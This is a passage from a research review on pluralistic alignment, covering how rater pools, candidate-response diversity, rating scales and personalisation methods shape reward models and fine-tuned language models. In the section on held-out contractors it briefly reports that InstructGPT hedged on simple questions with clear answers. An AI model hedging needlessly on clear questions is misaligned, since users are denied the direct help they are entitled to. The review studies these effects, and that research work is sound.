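People can also only choose between the responses they are shown, and adding raters does not remove this limit. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that current models write such similar answers that raters cannot express many of their preferences.

The study began with a survey of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers chose the other three by hand, two from opposite ends of a scale of values and one balanced between them. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression"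 values, which stress individual autonomy. In every country people's choices spread widely around the midpoint. The main analysis left out the times when people chose the Llama answer, so it doesn't show how often they preferred it.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to score the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular and self-expressive, a range that included only 41% of people's scores.

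Developers usually draw candidate responses independently, from one model several times or from several models. On average across the 21 models, only 15% of four-answer sets contained at least one answer that leaned traditional. If all prompts were alike, about one answer in 25 would lean traditional, and a developer would need about 23 independent answers for a 60% chance of including one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not reliably help.

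Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, a religious rater will pick one for some other reason, perhaps because it is shorter or kinder. A quality that both responses share cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so even a million more votes on the same candidates would not show whether raters like that quality.

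Their remedy, negatively correlated sampling, makes a type of response less likely to appear if the set already contains it. They applied it by asking one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither type.

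To see whether this improved learning, the researchers built three training sets from PRISM's prompts. One used independent answers from a single model, one used PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one used negatively correlated answers from a single model. They then tried to steer Llama models towards each of the four values using several methods, including DPO. With either kind of independent answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about half the time, which is no better than chance. With negatively correlated answers, they won about 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that a model can learn from negatively correlated answers, but not whether real users would be happier with the result, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the outcomes.

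Zhang and colleagues used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, with raters in the same five countries writing in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. They compared it with PRISM and HH-RLHF, a widely used set of Anthropic ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
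| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical (median) conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The last two rows matter most for the theory in the previous section. Researchers can see a split directly when ten raters judge the same prompt, and they can begin to estimate one person's preferences from 26 of that person's conversations.

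### What raters reward in different datasets

A model can learn something its developers never intended, even from a dataset with varied candidate responses. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find what raters reward without guessing it in advance.

The researchers convert each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret it directly. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that expresses each difference in terms of 32 features, with about four active for any one pair. They give a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active, and it describes the feature in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A second model labels 300 other pairs using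 only that phrase, and the researchers discard the feature if the labels don't match its actual values. They then estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

Predictions based only on these features achieved about two thirds of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. The features also agree fairly well with people's own explanations. When raters in Community Alignment explained a choice, 60% of the explanations matched one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33% for a set of inactive features.

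The first steps need only the responses, and their results support Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis. Candidate responses in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, while those in Community Alignment differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

Movva and colleagues then compared what raters chose across seven datasets. On Reddit, where users vote on one another's comments, jokes and informal language raise a response's chance of winning. Flippant jokes also help on LMArena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote, but they hurt in HH-RLHF. PRISM raters penalised an informal tone more than any other feature compared across datasets. LMArena voters' strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. HH-RLHF raters, by contrast,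 penalised answers that went along with violent or illegal requests by 14 points. PRISM raters disliked both responses that gave firm opinions on contested topics (8 points) and responses that declined to give any (14 points).

These datasets differ in their prompts, candidate responses and instructions as well as their raters. A person who enjoys a joke on Reddit might rate the same joke poorly in a paid task about abortion. The comparison shows that developers who mix such datasets, as many do, are training on contradictory signals, but it can't show how much of the contradiction comes from differences between raters.

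The votes against refusals affect training. A reward model trained on LMArena data got only 8.9% of safety questions right on a standard test, where guessing would get 25%. Reversing the 1,000 votes in which the anti-refusal feature was strongest raised the figure to 46.2%, with no loss on other subjects. A developer may decide not to follow its raters on some matters, including refusals, whoever the raters are.

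Varied candidate responses can also produce misleading preferences. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read examples and found that sustainability had little to do with the prompts, plausibly because they had asked a model for diverse values on everyday questions. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to mark down sustainability where it is relevant.

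Because Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, Movva and colleagues could also measure where individuals differ most. The largest difference, by a wide margin, was over whether an answer came in paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. PRISM's 50-word limit would have hidden much of this disagreement. Adjusting for this preference after 16 conversations with a person gave a 1.1% improvement in a measure of how well the researchers could predict that person's other choices.

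### How much disagreement is real

Differences between people are worth learning only if each person's preferences are reasonably stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not measure a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and that they often form a judgement on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

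PRISM identifies 683 pairs in which one person scored nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of them (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. In 44 cases the prompt and answer were exactly the same. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. A robustness check found inconsistent scores in 55% of about 44,000 pairs, but it appears to match pairs by prompt alone. Participants scored up to four different answers to each opening prompt, so many of those gaps may reflect a preference for one answer over another.

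Ghafouri and colleagues' other evidence comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset built to study disagreement. In it, 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, and many of the prompts were chosen to be borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 71% of cases a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person scored one version of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other 0.

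Ghafouri and colleagues' main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but the effect is smaller than this suggests. They divided the raters at the median, so the filter removes half of them, and then simulated panels of five, with a score of 50 as the cut-off for harmful. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the inconsistent half on 11 (7%). Together these make 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, which almost exactly matches the published figure.

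The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared the spread of each person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread of that person's scores on randomly chosen prompts. The prompts range from harmless to extreme by design. A rater who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 will look inconsistent, but may only be recognising that the second is more harmful.

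The consistent half of the raters rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Random carelessness would not obviously push scores in one direction. Whatever the cause, a developer who drops the inconsistent half to improve data quality also adopts a stricter standard of harm, which is a policy choice. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not use them to screen raters in advance.

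People don't always make the same choice twice, which also limits what individual adaptation can achieve. If someone repeats their own choice 80% of the time, even a perfect model of that person could match at most about 89% of their choices.

### Group or individual

Developers can recruit raters by age or country far more easily than by taste, so it matters how much of the variation in ratings such groups explain. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to a child, accounted for 27% of the variation in scores. The raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to combine. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in sexism labels, which left 8%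 for demographics and unexplained error together.

These shares are low partly because the texts differ so much from one another. A better test is whether knowing a rater's group helps predict their ratings once we allow for differences between individuals. If one harsh older rater judges 100 comments, an analysis that treats these as 100 separate pieces of evidence will make older people in general look harsh. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, avoided this problem by giving every rater a personal baseline. They studied four datasets of harmful language, and in the two they analysed in full, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but some mattered in combination with the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words influenced older raters' judgements more than younger raters'. The patterns varied between datasets, so it is risky to apply a finding about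 one group of raters to another task.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict ratings on six datasets, giving it no information about the rater, the rater's demographics, or some of the rater's earlier ratings. They tested it on people who were not in the training data. On the four larger datasets, earlier ratings improved predictions most. Demographics added little, except in a survey of US opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive. PRISM was one of the two smaller datasets, and its results were too noisy to support firm conclusions. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found no relevant association between ratings and raters' backgrounds.

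This can be true even though Petrova and colleagues found that age moves a model's rank by almost three places. Suppose 55% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer model A to model B. The two groups rank the models in opposite orders. Yet if the groups are the same size, age accounts for only 1% of the variation in votes, and guessing a person's choice from their age will be right 55% of the time.

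Individual taste can be learned from a few judgements, at least outside language models. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed about 20,000 people's judgements of faces, artworks, photographs, jokes and other things. Ten to twenty judgements were enough to predict a person's later ones better than the average person's judgements could, but the inferred taste did not reveal their demographics. For faces, the gains were modest, and people differed mainly in how much weight they gave to the same qualities. For artworks, 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the majority on a scale from abstract to figurative, though far fewer did when a different sample judged the same works. Adaptation helps only when people's preferences point in opposite directions, so it could help much more with artworks than with faces. Differences over paragraphs and lists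 look more like those over artworks.

Even if demographic groups explain little of the variation in ratings, collections of ratings can't show whether a more representative pool would produce much the same model. Because the final step of training exaggerates modest majorities, a shift from 52% to 48% among raters might reverse the answer that everyone gets. The same shift might have little effect if the candidate responses barely differ. To learn whether a model trained on one pool's ratings satisfies another pool, researchers have to train the model and have the second pool judge it, or at least people like the participants in Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026), who had taken part in PRISM and returned two years later to judge models trained on its ratings.

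## Training experiments that change or hold out the raters

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model can predict the choices of raters it wasn't trained on. They split the InstructGPT contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on four, and measured how often it predicted the fifth group's choices, repeating this until they had held out each group once. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on.

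Guessing would get 50%, so the models kept seven eighths of their advantage over guessing. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so both accuracies are respectable. Some of the 2.8-point drop may come from new texts rather than new raters. Most comparisons had a single judge, so the held-out contractors had mostly compared texts that nobody in the other four groups had judged.

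The researchers also hired new raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors and agreed with one another slightly more often (77%), so the result doesn't depend on screening. But GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all, and people who disagree about tone or politics can still agree about that. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and recommend studying broader groups and questions on which people disagree.

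The five-group test shows transfer only to people recruited and instructed in the same way. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions with clear answers, and the researchers suspect this came partly from their instruction to reward humility about uncertain claims. Held-out contractors would follow that instruction too, so the hedging would count as successful transfer even if users found it tiresome. The theoretical bound on the number of raters has the same limit, since it covers only the population the raters came from.

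### Crossing countries and recruitment channels

A stricter test leaves out a whole country. *Conditional Values* (2026) does this for each of 24 countries, using survey answers about AI instead of ratings of chatbot responses. It reports the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who holds an attitude above a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing. Models fitted within a country averaged 0.731, and models fitted on the other 23 countries averaged 0.654. The second group lost a third of the advantage over guessing, compared with an eighth among OpenAI's contractors, although this comparison is rough because the measures and questions differ. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the model fitted on the other countries scored below 0.55.

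*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models (2026)* further trains a general reward model on PRISM ratings from one country at a time, such as Chile or South Africa. This measures what local ratings add, not how well ratings from other countries transfer.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, also crossed recruitment channels. Their training preferences came from people who had never rated a response but had answered face-to-face interviews for the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. A language model turned each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a response that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. The researchers then used DPO to tune a separate copy of Llama 3.1 for each of five countries, with data from 100 people per country.

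In a blind test, 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan, recruited through Prolific, compared the models' responses. The table gives the estimated probability that they chose the model tuned on the survey data.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original Llama | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Llama tuned on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | not tested | 57% |

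The Brazilian figures and the 57% are not statistically distinguishable from 50%. India is therefore the only one of the two countries where the survey data clearly beat Community Alignment, which has real ratings from both.

The researchers asked which response was "more typical of values commonly held" in the country, not which one people liked better, because so small a sample could not represent a nation's personal tastes. They also used the 36 prompts on which an automated score separated the two models most, so the gap on ordinary requests is probably smaller.

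Agarwal and colleagues found that the tuned models resembled one another far more than the countries do. On GLOBE, a separate framework that scores societies on nine cultural dimensions, the models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles. Training the models to imitate the preferred responses, instead of using DPO, raised this to 30%. Much of the difference between populations can therefore be lost in training, even when a developer changes whose preferences are used.

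### Training on one group at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues varied the raters within a single experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, which gave 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering so that raters would see some offensive text.

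Raters who judged the same response disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These group differences come from an ordinal regression, so the percentages probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, and the gaps in average scores would be smaller.

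The researchers then used DPO to tune separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They did this with seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings. Models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those tuned on Black participants' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those tuned on men's. Each effect was limited to the quality being rated. For instance, tuning on women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

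Three further experiments kept all the raters and changed the technique. Two of them, again using toxicity ratings, varied the rating scale and how they handled disagreement.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity against the untuned model |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
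| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues report that the five-point scale was 22% more effective than the two-point scale, and that keeping every rating was 53% more effective than majority vote. These figures are relative, while the group effects are in percentage points, so they can't be compared directly. On the table's scale, the gap is about 0.035 between women's and men's ratings, 0.044 between five-point and two-point ratings, and 0.084 between keeping every rating and majority vote. The choice of rating scale therefore matters about as much as the raters' gender, and how developers treat disagreement matters more.

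Part of that gap may come from the amount of data. With about three raters per response, keeping every rating gives roughly three times as many training examples as keeping one. Requiring unanimity leaves only about 260 of the 1,761 responses. Averaging and picking one rater both produce one rating per response, so they are easier to compare, and averaging did much better (−0.229 against −0.146). This supports the researchers' claim that disagreement carries information. So does *Whose Preferences?* (2024), which trained content-moderation classifiers on fairness judgements from one demographic group at a time. It used every individual judgement because classifiers trained only on majority votes were less accurate.

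The last experiment compared DPO with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to the same prompt against one another. When the training targeted both toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO lowered it by 0.020. DPO trained on toxicity alone lowered it by 0.243, so adding emotional awareness as a second aim made the reduction about a third smaller. Adding that aim brought no statistically clear gain in emotional awareness.

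### Better according to whom

In this study, "better" means a higher score from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers found 85% agreement between its scores and those of human experts, but they did not ask new members of the groups to judge the models. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants had. A model tuned on Black participants' ratings learns from more generous judgements, and it loses points because GPT-4o-mini's scores follow a different standard. The result therefore doesn't show which model Black users would prefer.

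Finding out would require new members of both groups to judge both models. If each group preferred the model tuned on its own members' ratings, no single model would be best for both. If everyone preferred the model tuned on women's ratings, those ratings would be better training data, and a developer could use them for all users. Ali and colleagues' design cannot distinguish these cases. Their tests of the tuned models also did not measure helpfulness, and a model that dodged every question about gender would score well on toxicity.

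None of this is a flaw if raters have what Coyne calls the extension role, because the designers can then define toxicity as they like. But if the ratings serve as evidence of what users want, the score has to come from users.

Agarwal and colleagues' models changed little on gender equality, perhaps because the safety training already in Llama limited the change. Matching some countries' values more closely could mean endorsing unequal rights to work for men and women, which could make a model worse for many of the people who live there.

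### What finished reward models favour

Outsiders can rarely change a developer's rater pool, but they can test the reward models that developers publish. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) tested seven of them. She had each model score every answer option for 493 questions from Pew Research surveys, converted each question's scores into percentages, and measured how closely these matched the answers of 60 groups of Americans. She also did a similar comparison with PRISM participants.

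The choice of reward model had its largest effect on the overall match. On PRISM, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking of groups was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and were further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

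This is weak evidence that Southerners' tastes shaped the training data. A reward model that barely distinguishes the options produces nearly equal percentages, which will match whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. The same groups could therefore rank near the top for several models even if none of them learned those groups' opinions. At least two of the seven models learned from GPT-4's judgements instead of human ones. Yang collected most of the data in 2024, and newer models may differ.

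She also tried three ways of telling reward models which group to answer for. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without the instruction. A developer therefore can't count on a sentence in the prompt to make a reward model represent raters missing from its training data.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model, scored identical responses differently depending on the race or gender of the person described in the prompt. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was black or white, or female or male, and kept the pairs for which this should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. On average, the same response scored 0.243 points higher when the prompt described a white person instead of a black person,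 and 0.236 points higher for a man instead of a woman. The response scored higher with the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and with the male prompt in 73.8%.

Most of this difference is harmless in training, because reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, and a bonus that every response to a "male" prompt receives cancels out. The harmful part appears when we group responses by the prompt they were originally written for.

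| | Written for the white or male prompt | Written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Extra score under the white prompt | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Extra score under the male prompt | 0.379 | 0.088 |

For gender, the two figures average about 0.23, and this part cancels. Half the difference between them, about 0.15, is a bonus for responses written for a person of the gender in the prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this bonus would turn an even choice between two responses into a predicted preference of 54 to 46 for the one written for that gender. Training then rewards the language model for answering men and women differently when the question gives no reason to.

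Demir and colleagues confirmed this by training a small language model on the reward model's scores. The language model became more helpful, but the differences in how it treated the groups grew. Three AI judges also rated it less consistent in advice, tone and assumed ability. The experiment did not vary the raters, so it doesn't show whether the bias came from human ratings, the developers' selection of preference data, or the underlying language model.

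### When a reward model's bias stays behind

A bias in the reward model does not always reach the language model. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) used 554 opinion questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had a reward model called Starling score answers naming each of 181 countries. Starling's ranking closely matched a 2017 Gallup poll of what Americans think of other countries, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But the language model tuned with Starling's scores did not reproduce this ranking, and its opinions stayed close to those of the base model.

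The researchers' explanation is that the tuning prompts rarely included questions like these, so the scores could not affect the answers. Demir and colleagues trained on prompts that mentioned race and gender, and the bias did carry over to the tuned model. A rater pool's tastes therefore matter most on the subjects that the training prompts cover, and an audit of the reward model alone can overstate its influence on other subjects.

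Ryan and colleagues also found that tuning helped some users more than others. They gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and had them guess the word. Before tuning, accuracy differed between the dialects by about one percentage point. Tuning raised accuracy for all three but widened the gap to as much as 17.1 points in favour of American English.

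This is weak evidence about human raters, however. Most of the gap appeared when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Three of the four chat models tested also learned their preferences from GPT-4. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, was trained on human ratings, and its answers to international survey questions moved towards American opinion and away from that of Jordan, China and Nigeria. Meta had not released the model as it was before preference training, so nobody outside the company could tell which step caused the shift.

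### One model for the worst-off group

Developers could respond to these problems without giving each user a different model. Ouyang and colleagues suggested one option in 2022, which was to give more weight to raters from a minority group when a text affects that group most. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned a similar idea into a training method. They prove that a single reward model cannot properly represent sufficiently diverse preferences. They then fit several, by alternately estimating which reward model best explains each rater's choices and refitting the models to match. Finally, they train one language model π to maximise

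min over groups k of E[r_k(x, y)]

where r_k is the reward model for group k and E is the average over the responses that π writes. Training therefore always works on whichever group is currently worst served.

In the earlier example, 60% of people gain 1 from response X and the other 40% gain 5 from response Y. Pooled training always produces X. The max-min model produces X five times in six and Y otherwise, so the majority's average gain falls from 1 to 0.83 and the minority's rises from 0 to 0.83. The average across everyone is still well below the 2.0 that always producing Y would give.

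The result also depends on the numbers 1 and 5 being comparable. If the minority's benefit were 1 instead of 5, the model would produce each response half the time. Votes don't record how strongly people feel, so a developer who fits one reward model per group has to assume that a point means the same for every group. A group that answers more consistently will get larger scores, whether or not it cares more.

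*MPO* (2025) notes that max-min training is unstable because its objectives compete, and that fitting several reward models and then running reinforcement learning against all of them takes a lot of computation. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that max-min training also performs badly when some groups supply much less data than others. This is a serious weakness, since the group that most needs protection is often the one with the fewest raters. *SharedRep-RLHF* uses everyone's ratings to learn features that the groups have in common, and it did better than max-min training in almost all its experiments.

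*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) avoids separate reward models. It applies DPO to each group's comparisons and shifts weight during training towards the group with the highest loss. In its tests, this improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the differences between groups. The result is a single model, but the method adds the user's group to the prompt, so developers who don't have that information can't use it as designed.

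Two methods from 2025 need no group labels. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) finds the weights for the comparisons in each batch that would make the reward model's loss largest, while staying within a set distance of the real data, and trains the model with those weights. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same principle to DPO. The comparisons that gain weight are the ones the model predicts worst. Some will come from people with minority tastes and others from raters who clicked the wrong button, and neither method separates the two.

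Demir and colleagues study a different kind of fairness, in which a model gives everyone equally good answers when group membership is irrelevant. Their most successful method generates responses to two versions of a prompt that differ in the race or gender they mention. It then swaps the words for race or gender in the responses so that they all refer to the same person, scores them under the same prompt, and penalises any difference between the two average scores. This method kept almost all the gain in helpfulness, and the AI judges rated it the most consistent. It slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it.

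The method also has drawbacks. Each training run took about 30 hours on three large graphics processors, and the researchers needed a dataset of 2,582 matched pairs, whose only demographic categories are black, white, female and male. Someone also has to decide when a difference in treatment is justified. The researchers labelled 1,737 pairs as needing the same answer, 379 as needing different answers, and 466 as open to either. They acknowledge that these labels rest on contestable judgements.

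Developers who train a model for the worst-off group have to choose which groups to consider. They can easily record age or country, but training for the worst-off age group would do almost nothing for the minority who prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, unless those people were about the same age.

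## Offline experiments on adapting a model to each user

A developer can also adapt the model to each person who uses it. This requires some information from every new user, who chooses between responses, answers a questionnaire or writes a description of themselves, depending on the method. Researchers have mostly tested these methods offline, without anyone using the adapted model. They check whether it predicts choices that people or simulated users have already made, or they use another AI model to judge what it writes.

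### A learned embedding for each user

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, changed DPO so that one language model can serve people with opposite tastes. A language model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. Personalised DPO puts a few extra lists, called the user embedding, in front of the prompt (ten in the first two experiments). These lists match no real words, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model until the model favours the responses that the user chose.

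In one version, a user's embedding is a generic embedding, the same for everyone, plus a personal adjustment. In another, all users share K components, v₁ to v_K, and each user u has a personal mixture of them:

e_u = w_u1 · v₁ + w_u2 · v₂ + … + w_uK · v_K

If each list holds 4,096 numbers, ten lists hold 40,960 numbers per user. With ten shared components, each user needs only ten weights. Park and colleagues get the same kind of reduction from shared features.

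Suppose user u preferred response y to response y′. The loss for that comparison is

−α · log σ(β[s(y, u) − s(y′, u)]) − (1 − α) · log σ(β[s(y, 0) − s(y′, 0)])

where s(y, u) = log[π(y|x, u) / π₀(y|x)] measures how much more likely the model has become to write y for user u, and 0 stands for the generic embedding. The left-hand term is the ordinary DPO loss with the user's own embedding. The right-hand term is the same loss on the same comparison with the generic one, and α sets the balance between them.

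Suppose ten users compare two summaries, and seven prefer the longer one. The generic term uses all ten votes, so the model learns to predict a 70% preference for the longer summary, as it would in pooled training. The user-specific term ties each vote to that user's embedding, so the model can predict all ten choices correctly. A new user gets the generic embedding, so the model behaves roughly as it would after pooled training. New users don't have to supply anything, but the model adapts to them only if they write a description of themselves, which it receives along with the prompt.

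Li and colleagues took ten workers who had rated summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their real choices with a rule, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The tuned model wrote longer summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. The researchers count this as ideal behaviour because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who always picks the shorter text has an infinitely strong preference for brevity, and the shortest possible text is an empty one. The experiment shows that the method can recover opposite tastes from choices alone. It also shows a danger, because a person who picks the shorter of two decent summaries still wants a summary.

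In a second test, GPT-4 made the choices for six artificial users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. GPT-4 also judged the results, preferring the personalised model's responses to those of ordinary DPO 91% of the time. It preferred them 70% of the time to responses from the untuned model with each user's tastes described in its prompt, even though the personalised model never saw that description.

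The third test used real people's ratings from PRISM, but GPT-4o judged the responses in their place. It compared responses to 76 prompts from 20 participants, using each participant's survey answers, feedback and other ratings. It chose personalised DPO over ordinary DPO 62–66% of the time, although both models were given the participants' descriptions of themselves. A tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equal models would each score above 50%, and a sample of 76 has a margin of error of about 11 points. Half of the 20 participants were absent from the training data, but the published win rates combine them with the others, so they don't show how much a new user gains.

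### Shared features and personal weights

Adapting the reward model is another option. Barreto and colleagues built one in which each response has d features, and user h has a weight for each:

r_h(x, y) = w_h1 · φ₁(x, y) + … + w_hd · φ_d(x, y)

Training has two stages. In the first, the developer uses comparisons from many raters, labelled with anonymous rater IDs, to learn the features and every rater's weights together. Nobody has to name the features or explain their taste. In the second, the developer freezes the features and uses a new user's comparisons to set only that person's weights. This is logistic regression, a simple statistical problem in which the calculation can't get stuck on a solution that isn't the best one.

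Suppose training has produced two features that happen to correspond to warmth and brevity. A new user starts with both weights at zero and chooses between two responses three times. After each choice, the weights move in the direction of the chosen response, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected one.

| Choice | Chosen response compared with the rejected one | Predicted chance of that choice | Weights afterwards (warmth, brevity) |
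|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warmer by 1 | 50% | 0.50, 0 |
| 2 | Longer by 1 | 50% | 0.50, −0.50 |
| 3 | Warmer by 1, shorter by 0.5 | 56% | 0.94, −0.28 |

If one response in the next pair is warmer by 1 and shorter by 1, its score is higher by 0.94 − 0.28 = 0.66, and the model predicts that the newcomer will choose it 66% of the time. Real adaptation goes over the same choices many times. If the newcomer cares about humour and no feature captures it, the model cannot learn that preference, however many choices the newcomer makes.

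Barreto and colleagues tested the design on artificial users, each of whom either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable qualities of a text, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its share of vowels. That gives 8,192 possible users. In the standard setting, the model learned from 60 of them and then predicted the choices of 500 others.

| Comparisons from each new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
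|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55% | 57% | 59% | 71% | 77% | 79% |

A pooled reward model, which needs no ratings from the new user, scored 63%. The adaptive model did worse than this generic one when it had five comparisons or fewer, because many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes are consistent with so few choices. A product built this way would do better to give new users the generic version until they had made about ten choices.

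The researchers also varied the number of raters from 20 to 100. As the number rose, predictions for new users improved, in line with the theorem about raters, but predictions for the raters in the training set got worse, since one set of features had to fit more people. The researchers lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters to keep the number of examples per rater constant, so the experiment doesn't test their advice to spread a fixed budget over as many raters as possible.

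The experiments varied how much people differed by changing the probability that a user likes each quality. At 50%, tastes vary as much as possible, and near 100% almost everyone agrees. The pooled model did worse as tastes diverged, while the adaptive model was barely affected, provided it had at least 32 features. In another test, the raters came from a population with a different mix of tastes than the users. Both models lost accuracy, but the pooled model lost far more. The adaptive model mainly needs raters whose choices reveal which qualities matter to people, while the pooled model also needs the raters' tastes to occur in the same proportions as the users'.

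The researchers gave several other methods ten comparisons from each new user. Fitting new weights to the pooled model's features scored 63%, no better than the unadapted model. This suggests that a developer who throws away rater IDs during training cannot easily make up for it later. A version of the design by Park and colleagues scored 52–55%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with the ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. Barreto and colleagues suspect that both judged answers by general quality, which has little to do with vowels. When the artificial user's preferences instead depended only on helpfulness, both scored 62–64%, but Gemini scored 63% even without examples.

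In a test closer to real use, the adapted reward model picked the best of up to 40 responses. The artificial users preferred its picks to the pooled model's, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates. The researchers also replaced the artificial users with published reward models trained on human ratings, holding out one at a time. With 50 comparisons, the adaptive design matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. However, the researchers had kept only pairs on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the result covers the cases where adaptation can help most.

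### Inferring a user's type from a few choices

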